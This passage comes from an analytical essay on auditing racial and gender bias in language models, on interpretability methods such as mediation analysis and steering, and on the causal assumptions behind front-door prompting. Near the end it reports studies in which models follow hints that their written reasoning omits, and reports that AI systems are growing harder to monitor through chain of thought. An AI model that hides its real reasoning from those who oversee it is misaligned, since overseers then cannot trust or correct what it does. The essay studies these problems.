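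Gao and colleagues describe the racial gap in GPT-3.5 as larger than the one among human employers, which they cite as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the employers' gap is 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. The two gaps are also hard to compare because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, while the companies contacted 24%.

A model can respond to names often and still have an average gap near zero. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), but the changes went in each direction almost equally often. An experiment that shows each employer an application under only one name cannot reveal this, because it measures averages and never records both decisions for the same applicant. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with names, because models can give different answers to the same prompt even on the setting that Gao and colleagues used. They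 did not report how often this happened.

### Assessments of pain

Doctors in the United States give racial and ethnic minority patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model could learn this from medical text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same disparity in 17 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They ran some models both with and without written reasoning, which gave 24 configurations. They collected responses to more than 37,000 prompts through one commercial service for $14.68.

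Every configuration assessed six cases that Young and Matthews had prepared, and 17 configurations also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Each case appeared with eight identities, covering four racial groups and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or suggested through a name. Young and Matthews compared the results for each identity with those for a White man with the same case.

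None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A study that is too small can also produce this result, so the study also tested for equivalence, which requires the plausible range of a difference to lie entirely within a chosen margin around zero. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence was weaker for how often a model offered an opioid. Nine of those 238 differences failed the test with a margin of 10 percentage points, and all of them would pass only with a margin of about 16 points. An earlier test of four models on the six prepared cases could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

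Six differences were significant under a less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration. All came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. Replacing the patient's identity changed answers more often than repeating the prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point. The choice of model made a much larger difference. One model recommended the high dose for White men in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

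The design of an audit can easily affect its result. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating. The models mostly copied that number, so no disparity could appear, and Young and Matthews removed the rating. In a later test, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. An audit that used only that name for White men would have suggested a bias against White men in general.

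### Do the older patterns persist?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for White names from their pretraining text, that later training reversed it, and that better methods then moved models towards neutrality. This would fit the finding that OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after each later stage of training. But the evidence for a change between generations depends on a single model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024 favoured women and minorities. The two audits' results could differ because of the model version, the applications or the question, since one audit used a rating of a long file and the other used a yes or no answer about a short profile.

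Release dates also don't explain the results of *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025). The researchers combined 42 prompts with 40 names and asked for numbers, such as a starting salary or an opening offer for a used bicycle. They ran each combination 100 times on their main model, GPT-4, which gave 168,000 responses. Names associated with White men led to the best outcomes and names associated with Black women to the worst. Results were similar for other models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which come from the same period as models that favoured Black names in the screening audit. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the estimated value of a car, removed most of the gaps.

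The wording of a job advertisement can change the direction of the bias too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that models favoured non-White candidates when a posting used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded phrases about "cultural fit". Gao and colleagues gave their models only the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, so their audit could not detect such a penalty. Newer models thus show no general preference for White names when they screen short profiles, but the older pattern persists in some other tasks and with some wordings.

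Auditors accept that their results hold only for the prompts and models they tested. Gaebler and colleagues recommend a new audit for each application. Young and Matthews recommend one for each configuration, because two copies of Gemma 3 with the same weights differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. The copies ran on different software and stored the weights at different numerical precision.

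### The effect of a signal and the disparity among real users

Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that, strictly speaking, their experiment measured the effect of how a name sounds and not of race itself. Salinas and colleagues make the same point about models, and argue that a gap between names may be evidence of disparate impact but does not directly show disparate treatment. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, while disparate impact means that a rule that does not mention race disadvantages a group without good reason. Kline and colleagues agree on how to measure the effect of a name but classify it differently. They hold that an employer who responds to the race that a name suggests has engaged in disparate treatment.

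Real applicants also differ in more than their names. Let f(n, c) be the probability that a model recommends an applicant with name type n and the remaining file c. The disparity between real applicants with w names and b names has two parts:

Σ_c f(w, c) P(c | w) − Σ_c f(b, c) P(c | b)
= Σ_c [f(w, c) − f(b, c)] P(c | w) + Σ_c f(b, c) [P(c | w) − P(c | b)].

The first sum, which an audit can measure, is the effect of changing the name, averaged over the files of w applicants. The second sum comes from differences between the two groups' files, and changing names gives no information about it.

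If every application in the hiring example states whether the person had the background advantage, the name stops affecting the model's predictions, so an audit of names would find an effect of zero. But 80% of real w applicants and 20% of real b applicants have the advantage, so the average predictions are still 0.62 and 0.38. The whole 24-point disparity comes from the second sum.

Some rules concern the total disparity. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A federal rule of thumb treats a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign. When Gaebler and colleagues ran the original teaching applications through 11 models, almost all produced a ratio that low for at least one hiring threshold, even though changing the names and other signals moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points. Some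 of these ratios are imprecise because few applicants passed the highest thresholds.

Gaebler and colleagues also consider a system that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group membership before the model reads an application. An audit that changed the names would correctly find no effect. The model could still infer the applicant's group from the rest of the file, such as a job that mostly women hold or a dialect in the interview, and penalise the applicant for it. In the teaching applications, a simple statistical classifier predicted race and gender about as well after these deletions as before. The deletions also made little difference to the selection ratios for GPT-3.5. The ratios would also stay the same if GPT-3.5 responded only to qualifications that differed between the groups, so this result does not show that it inferred anyone's group.

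## The view that the hidden variable can be found inside the model

Selection ratios could not show whether GPT-3.5 inferred an applicant's group, because several mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Anyone who has a model's parameters can study the mechanism itself by recording every number the model computes between prompt and answer, changing some of them and letting the computation continue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, use this access to look for the variable behind a disparity.

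A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and units called neurons process the result. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where an attribute such as gender may correspond to a direction.

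### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a model trained on the hiring records uses the name to estimate the probability m that an applicant had the background advantage. It stores the estimate in one activation, M, and predicts a job with probability 0.3 + 0.4m. A w name sets M to 0.8, which gives a prediction of 0.62, and a b name sets it to 0.2, which gives 0.38. M is a mediator between name and prediction, and a researcher can test this with combinations that no ordinary prompt produces:

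- To find the direct effect, change the name from w to b but hold M at 0.8. The prediction stays at 0.62, so the direct effect is zero.
- To find the indirect effect, keep the w name but set M to 0.2. The prediction falls to 0.38, so the indirect effect is −24 percentage points.

In general, let M(x) be the activation that prompt x produces, and let Y(x, m) be the output when the prompt is x and the activation is m. Changing the prompt from x₀ to x₁ has these effects:

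- total: Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- direct: Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- indirect: Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

Direct and indirect effects belong to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, which is usually out of reach in studies of people. But researchers know a network's equations and can run the same prompt as often as necessary.

### A sentence about a nurse

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They measured relative changes instead of differences. One of their examples works like this:

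1. Run "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
3. Divide the second ratio by the first and subtract 1. The total effect is about 93.
4. Save the activation of one component, such as a neuron, from the second run. Run the nurse sentence again with the saved value in place of the component's own. The relative change in the ratio is the indirect effect through that component.
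5. For the direct effect, run the sentence about the man with the component's activation from the nurse sentence.

Vig and colleagues built 2,873 sentences from 17 templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same network with random parameters, so the effect came from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each word, and in the first layer after them.

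Vig and colleagues used other sentences to test how the model interprets a pronoun, such as "she" in a sentence about a nurse who examines a farmer. For these sentences, they swapped the activity of attention heads. Swapping 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as large an effect as swapping all of them.

Vig and colleagues describe these components as carrying gender bias, but the test also picks up ordinary grammar. The word "man" specifies a person's gender, which "nurse" only suggests. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse sentence. If its ratio for the sentence with "man" were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry information the model needs to choose the right pronoun.

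### Removing race and gender directions

Once researchers have found where a model represents an attribute, they can change that representation while the model is in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models screen real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added text from a company's careers pages, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

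To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a separate set of synthetic prompts, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages, after adjusting for how much each activation varies. Let u be this direction, with length 1, and let h be the list of activations for a token. The number u·h measures how far h lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure. The method replaces h with

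h′ = h − (u·h − b)u.

As a result, u·h′ equals b regardless of the name on the résumé. In the hiring example, the same operation would set M to 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, for every applicant, so both predictions would be 0.50. Karvonen and Marks applied the operation to race and gender at every layer and every token.

The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most tests and were always below 2.5. Where there had been little bias to begin with, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly:

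| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

The method also worked on anonymous résumés that mentioned a college's alumni network. Some named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and neutralising the race direction removed most of the gap. The colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, but the race direction came from prompts unrelated to colleges. The models were therefore probably responding to race, which an audit of names could not have shown.

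The effects of cues unrelated to social groups have proved harder to remove. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes subtracting a bias direction from models' activations, at a strength chosen to preserve at least 90% of the answers that had been correct despite the cue. For biases such as following a suggested answer, the subtraction recovered only about 15–20% of the answers that the cue had changed.

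### Steering without a clear location

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) combine mediation analysis with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. They intend the framework for any transformer but tested it on TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables instead of text. They used two datasets, one on urinary tract infections in young children and one on reoffending by defendants in Florida.

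For each record, they made a counterfactual version with the person's race changed. In some versions, nothing else changed. In others, a small language model also changed features that race might affect, which is closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. The difference between the activations for a record and its counterfactual gave a steering vector. They measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for the two.

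Unfairness fell in seven of the eight combinations of steering vector and dataset, and rose by 16.5 percentage points in the eighth. The largest fall was 15.4 points, in a combination where accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Vectors based on the language model's counterfactuals reduced unfairness by 1.8 to 8.8 points and accuracy by at most 2 points.

These results are weak evidence that Anderson and colleagues found where TabPFN represents race. They steered the layer that seemed to matter most, but disabling it removed only 1.6% of the effect of race. If they added the same vector to a record and its counterfactual, the difference between the two records' activations in that layer did not change. The reduction from steering must then come from later processing, perhaps because steering moves the predictions into a range where they respond less to any feature. Karvonen and Marks's method avoids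 this problem because it gives both groups the same value along the direction.

### Information that the model does not use

Researchers often look for an attribute by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers and shrank only in the last one. This difference was much smaller when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, so it reflected more than the spelling of the names.

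Tripathy and Buckmann reply to the objection by adding the average Black–White difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. At the highest strength, steering in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. When they steered refused applications with Black names in the opposite direction, few decisions changed. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on approved applications with *Black* names.

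They also had another model write instructions that did not mention race but would disadvantage applicants with Black names. The gaps in approval rates were much larger for the two instructions that told the model to consider names (27.6 and 21.6 points) than for the two that did not mention names (7.8 and 1.8 points).

These experiments show that Gemma-3 *could* use the information, which matters for security, but not that it did so in its original decisions. Equal approval rates don't rule out that it did, because two internal routes could have cancelled each other out, as the direct and inferred effects of price did in the milk example. Setting the race direction to its midpoint would help distinguish the two cases. If the model didn't use the direction, nothing would change, but if two effects had been cancelling out, a gap in approval rates would appear.

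Information about a user can also affect one output and not another. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a user's race and gender changed models' internal estimates of the user's expertise but had little effect on the reading level of the models' answers, while socioeconomic status changed both.

### Activations the model would not produce by itself

An intervention may put the network into a state that no prompt could cause, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Tripathy and Buckmann's race difference was about 1% as large as a typical list of activations, so multiplying it by 40 shifted the activations by about 40% of their size, which is more than a change of name ever does.

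Even swapping ordinary values can create an unusual state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that several common methods produce such unnatural states. Some are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others may activate pathways the model never normally uses and still produce the answer the researcher expected.

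In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a misleading result of this kind in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had only removed a constant that later layers relied on, rather than knowledge about capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from other questions made no difference. In Karvonen and Marks's early tests, zeroing the demographic directions likewise left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers, which is why they used the midpoint.

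*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines how often an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. In four language models, Liu and Chen planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then ran a standard search for directions that change the answer when a researcher swaps their values. One task was to choose a pronoun after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". On this task, for three of the four types of planted pathway, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Checking how far the altered activations were from natural ones did not expose these cases.

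A planted pathway proves only that such errors are possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons being active outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share was about 30% for a restricted search on a grammar task. Their method can also miss pathways where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The objection is therefore strongest against large multiples of a steering vector and against searches that optimise for a particular answer. It is weaker against setting the activation along a direction to the midpoint between two groups, though doing this in every layer at once can still produce unusual combinations.

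### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Different internal mechanisms may explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that might do the task by itself. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways.

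Language models are far larger and do many tasks at once, which might leave less room for alternatives. Yavuz tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This method worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so neither was the only mechanism.

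Steering vectors have a similar problem, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show with linear algebra. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

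so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if later layers respond only to the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) are equivalent. In one experiment, two vectors for positive sentiment that pointed in largely opposite directions led to similar scores. This is less striking than it sounds, since the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues suggest that for some purposes it may be enough for an explanation to predict a model's behaviour and let people control it. Karvonen and Marks's direction meets that standard, because it reduced gaps in prompts unlike those it came from. Another reply is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), researchers can match any network to any algorithm if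 the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated, but not if it must be linear. Requiring linearity rules out many empty explanations, although Venkatesh and Kurapath's vectors are linear and still not unique.

The alternatives also aren't always different descriptions of the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis of circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor can accept this if the goal is to reduce a disparity, but not if the goal is to name its cause.

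### Mediator or confounder

The front-door methods assume a hidden variable U that affects the prompt. A direction inside the model cannot be U, because the network computes its activations from the prompt. It can at most be a mediator, so finding a race direction that carries a disparity does not support the claim that something confounds prompt and answer.

The direction could still be the model's estimate of a circumstance that the prompt leaves out. In the hiring example, M is an estimate of the background advantage, not the advantage itself. Setting M to 0.5 makes the predictions equal but doesn't change who had the advantage.

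Even the claim that M is an estimate of the advantage needs a further test. If prompts state only names, an activation that represents the type of name can't be distinguished from one that represents the inferred advantage, since each takes one value for w names and another for b names. Prompts that also state the advantage can distinguish them, because an activation that represents the advantage should then be the same for both types of name, while one that represents the type of name should still differ. Karvonen and Marks's college experiment, a test of this kind, showed that their direction represents more than names, but it could not distinguish race itself from other things that models associate with race.

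## Whether prompt and answer are confounded at all

Front-door methods assume that a hidden confounder U affects the prompt X, but a caller who chooses the prompt removes that effect. Defenders of these methods could reply that ordinary users write prompts that share causes with the training text, or that do(X) may describe the answer an unbiased reasoner would give rather than the result of an experiment. Either reply changes what the formula is supposed to estimate.

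### A fixed model and a complete prompt

A model's answer depends on the full text of the prompt, the parameters θ and the random draws N that select each token:

Y = f(X, θ, N).

U may have influenced θ during training, and it may influence which prompts people write. But θ is the same for every prompt that the model receives, and a constant cannot be correlated with anything. The random draws do not depend on who wrote the prompt either. For any prompt x, therefore,

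P(y | do(x)) = P(f(x, θ, N) = y) = P(y | x).

If X is the whole prompt, U can affect the answer only through X, so no back-door path remains. This holds whether ordinary users write the prompts or an experimenter assigns them.

In the misconception example, prompt and answer appear confounded because X recorded only whether the prompt suggested a certain wrong answer. The confounder U was whether the topic involved a misconception, and an analyst can record that too, since the topic is in the prompt. On topics with a misconception, the model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 60% without it. On the other topics, the rates are 40% and 20%. Back-door adjustment for the topic gives the correct overall rates of 60% with the suggestion and 40% without it, so no mediator is needed. An analyst who cannot sort prompts by topic can delete the suggestion from each one and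 run the model again.

The first reply is therefore right about one kind of study, because conversation logs can be confounded when someone compares prompts that differ in one feature and ignores the rest of the text. A confounder can also stay hidden if the records are incomplete. For example, a company might add notes about a user to the text the model reads but leave them out of the logs. The user's interests would then affect both the question and, through the notes, the answer. Wu and colleagues argue that users' questions depend on what models have learned, which makes most sense when the data cover several models. People who write in Finnish may choose a model trained on more Finnish text, but recording which model answered blocks that path.

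Adjusting logs in this way estimates the average effect of a suggestion, but it doesn't determine how a model should answer one user's question, which is the purpose of the front-door methods.

Some of the evidence for a hidden confounder also comes from interventions. Zhang and colleagues point to the fall in accuracy on adversarial questions as a sign of bias from pretraining. For two of the three tasks, the TextFlint software made those questions by altering existing ones, so the fall is an effect of the changed text on the answers. A front-door calculation is meant to preserve such effects, since it removes only the part of the association between prompt and answer that the prompt did not cause.

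### The answer of an unbiased reasoner

P(y | do(x)) still includes the bias from pretraining because, as the back-door formula shows, it averages over all values of U, including the biased ones. Zhao and colleagues regard the answer with the largest causal effect as the most reliable or correct one, and Zhang and colleagues hope for answers that are "more causal, faithful and unbiased". This reading treats P(y | do(x)) as what the model would say if pretraining had not biased it. An unbiased reasoner would instead need U set to some neutral value u*, which gives P(y | do(x), do(u*)). In the misconception example, the front-door formula estimates the average probability that a prompt with the suggestion produces the wrong answer, which is 0.60. Setting U to 0 lowers that probability to 0.40.

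It is also unclear what values U can take. If each value is a possible training history, averaging over U requires answers from models with different histories, and a single model has only one, however many chains of thought it writes. Zhang and colleagues also describe U as an implicit conclusion that the model reaches while it works. Such a conclusion can differ between runs, but the model reaches it after reading the prompt, so the arrow runs from X to U and U is a mediator. Sampling many answers to the same prompt already averages over it.

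Zhao and colleagues argue that a user's query is fixed and therefore cannot be intervened on directly, so they alter the supporting documents to imitate an intervention. But a researcher can intervene directly on the query to a finished model, because do(X=x) only means sending the model x, and the researcher can choose any x.

### When the prompt also affects the answer directly

Even without confounding, the front-door formula gives the wrong result if the prompt affects the answer other than through the written reasoning R. Suppose half of all prompts, chosen at random, contain a cue (X=1). The reasoning supports the answer that the cue favours (R=1) with probability 0.2 + 0.6X. The model gives that answer (Y=1) with probability 0.2 + 0.2R + 0.5X, so the cue also affects the answer directly.

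The true rates follow from averaging over the reasoning:

- with the cue, 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.86;
- without the cue, 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24.

The effect is 0.62. The front-door formula first averages over both kinds of prompt for each kind of reasoning. Reasoning that supports the answer gets (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and reasoning that does not gets (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. It then weights these by how often each kind of reasoning follows each prompt:

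- with the cue, 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.61;
- without the cue, 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.49.

The formula gives an effect of 0.12, which is only the part that passes through the reasoning (0.6 × 0.2). It leaves out the direct effect of 0.50. If the cue were a name and the answer a rejection, an auditor who relied on the formula would report a disparity of 12 percentage points when the model's actual disparity was 62 points.

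Records of prompts, reasoning and answers would not reveal the mistake. Suppose that in a second system, a hidden U always equals X in the records, and the answer depends on U instead of directly on X, with probability 0.2 + 0.2R + 0.5U. The records look the same, but now the front-door conditions hold and 0.12 is the true effect. Assigning the cue at random would distinguish the two systems, since the gap would be 62 points in the first system and 12 in the second. But that experiment would measure the effect directly, so the formula would be unnecessary.

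Zhang and colleagues' method, Causal Prompting, partly avoids this error by departing from the formula. The second-round prompt contains new demonstrations but keeps the test question, since changing the question would change its meaning. The question can still affect the answer directly, but the sum no longer runs over other questions, so it cannot remove confounding between question and answer.

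### How much of the answer passes through the reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, the answer tokens can draw on the prompt as well as on the reasoning, so there is always a direct route from prompt to answer. Zhang and colleagues' own argument for U suggests that models use this route, because it cites earlier studies in which the final answer did not follow from the written chain of thought. If this is common, the chain cannot carry the whole effect of the prompt.

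Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an option the model had not chosen. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option, a line of metadata, or black squares marking it. In every setting, when a model switched to the hinted option, the hint was missing from its reasoning at least 80% of the time.

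Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava took cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint and replaced all of the reasoning with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, with rates of up to 60%. In the rest, the model gave the hinted answer without any reasoning. This test only shows what the prompt can do alone, and a model may still use its reasoning when it has some. A separate mediation analysis found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can carry part of the hint's influence, but front-door adjustment requires the reasoning to carry all of it.

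Another of their tests concerns the assumption that U does not affect the reasoning. They adjusted a model's parameters to make it forget one step of its reasoning, then asked it for an answer with no written reasoning. They tested only cases where the model had originally given the same answer with and without a reasoning chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains tested contained a step that the model could not forget without changing its answer. The same stored knowledge thus seems to produce both the written step and the answer. If U is something that a model learned in pretraining, it probably affects the reasoning R as well as the answer Y, which violates the other two front-door conditions. Forgetting a step may also disturb other knowledge, although they tried to limit this.

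*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) intervenes on models' internal features and finds that they have similar effects on the answer whether they act through written reasoning or directly. This suggests that models can use the same information either way.

Developers can close the direct route from instruction to answer by changing the model. *CASE* (2026) describes a method that stops the model from accessing the instruction when it answers, so the instruction can affect the answer only through what the model computed while reasoning. But those computations may contain information that the written reasoning does not. It is simpler to delete the instruction and have the model answer from the written reasoning alone. This was less accurate than blocking access, perhaps because the text lacked some information or because the model was not used to answering without a question.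 A test of the altered model does not show that the reasoning carries the instruction's whole effect in the original model.

Some models think at length before giving a visible explanation. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) represents the thinking and the explanation as separate variables. If a company publishes only the explanation, an analyst has no record of the thinking, which is part of the path from prompt to answer.

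The direct route is also likely to matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing down their steps, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The ability to reason silently does not prove that a model did so in a given case, but it makes full mediation by the written text a less plausible default.

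### What remains when the sum over queries is dropped

Conditional front-door prompting loses its correction for U when Zhao and colleagues treat the query as a constant and drop the sum over x′. The last factor of the formula still needs a query, and the only one left is x, the query that the user asked. For each set of documents e, the remaining expression is

Σ_r P(r | x, e) P(y | r, x, e) = Σ_r P(y, r | x, e) = P(y | x, e).

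The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second sums over all possible reasoning, which eliminates R. The result would be the same if R stood for the length of the reasoning or anything else recorded during the run, so the mediator contributes nothing to it.

What remains is an average over contexts, Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e). To see why it still contains the confounding, write each term as

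P(y | x, e) = Σ_u P(y | x, e, u) P(u | x, e).

In Zhao and colleagues' graph, U is independent of the documents, so the causal quantity should weight each value of U by P(u). The simplified formula instead weights it by P(u | x, e), its frequency among people who ask this query with these documents. If U influences what people ask, the two weights differ.

Li and colleagues drop the same sum and also hold the documents fixed. The sum over e then has only one term, so the formula reduces to P(y | x, e), the ordinary distribution of the model's answers given a question and its documents. Self-consistency estimates this distribution by counting answers.

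Averaging over documents is an odd goal for question answering, because the user wants an answer based on the documents supplied, not on others that might have come with the question. Zhao and colleagues give all the weight P(e) to their five altered versions of the text and none to the original. The alterations can change the right answer, so it is sensible to reward reasoning whose answers change too, but the formula does not imply that rule.

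### Other explanations for the gains in accuracy

The methods did improve accuracy, so something in them works. Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of Causal Prompting, with these results for LLaMA3 (percentage correct, or exact match for the last two datasets):

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.41 | 56.61 | 52.70 | 41.37 |
| Full method | 87.95 | 62.76 | 58.50 | 48.07 |
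| Random demonstrations | 86.13 | 52.99 | 56.90 | 47.38 |
| Random chains, equal weights | 84.46 | 56.70 | 56.40 | 47.12 |
| Clusters, every answer counted equally | 81.35 | 45.07 | 55.10 | 41.29 |
| One cluster | 83.40 | 44.14 | 55.60 | 32.19 |

Extra samples alone do not explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues ran self-consistency with up to 100 votes per question, its accuracy levelled off, while Causal Prompting's kept rising with more computation. Causal Prompting still does better with more chains, scoring 82.11% on GSM8K with eight initial chains and 87.95% with 40.

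Retrieving similar demonstrations explains some of the improvement, but how much depends on the dataset. With random demonstrations, the method kept 3.7 points of its 5.5-point advantage over self-consistency on GSM8K and 6.0 of 6.7 points on MuSiQue. On MATH, it fell below self-consistency. Li and colleagues found similar variation with GPT-3.5. Random demonstrations lowered their method's score by 0.25 points on GSM8K but by about 5 points on the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

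Random demonstrations are closer to the front-door formula and still beat self-consistency on three of the four datasets in the table, which a defender could cite as support. However, they also include corrected mistakes, which P(y | r, x′) does not include. The single-cluster version shows how much the corrections might explain, because it starts from one representative chain and so has no different kinds of reasoning to weight. It still scored higher than self-consistency on GSM8K and HotpotQA. It did much worse on MATH and MuSiQue, where starting from a variety of chains seems to matter more.

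The weights also have a simple explanation, since they may only correct a distortion that clustering introduces. In the merchant problem, one cluster contained 15 of the 40 chains and three clusters contained a single chain each. If every second-round answer counts equally, an isolated chain has as much influence as a group of 15. Choosing eight chains at random avoids this, because common kinds of reasoning are more likely to be chosen. That version beat self-consistency on all four datasets, though by only 0.09 points on MATH.

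The choice of which facts to alter matters most in conditional front-door prompting. Altering the least relevant entities instead of the most relevant ones lowered the average F1 score with LLaMA3 from 53.43 to 49.79, slightly below self-consistency's 50.17. The formula gives no reason to prefer changes to relevant facts, since P(e) is only the probability of a context, but the preference is easy to explain if the method works by finding reasoning that follows the documents.

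An equal-compute comparison could separate these explanations for Causal Prompting. Each system would generate the same total number of tokens per question, and all would use demonstrations built from the same retrieved questions:

- **Corrected self-consistency** would show the incorrect and corrected chains from the start and take a simple majority vote.
- **Causal Prompting** would run as published.
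- **Uncorrected Causal Prompting** would use the same two rounds and the same weights, but with ordinary solved examples in place of the corrected mistakes.

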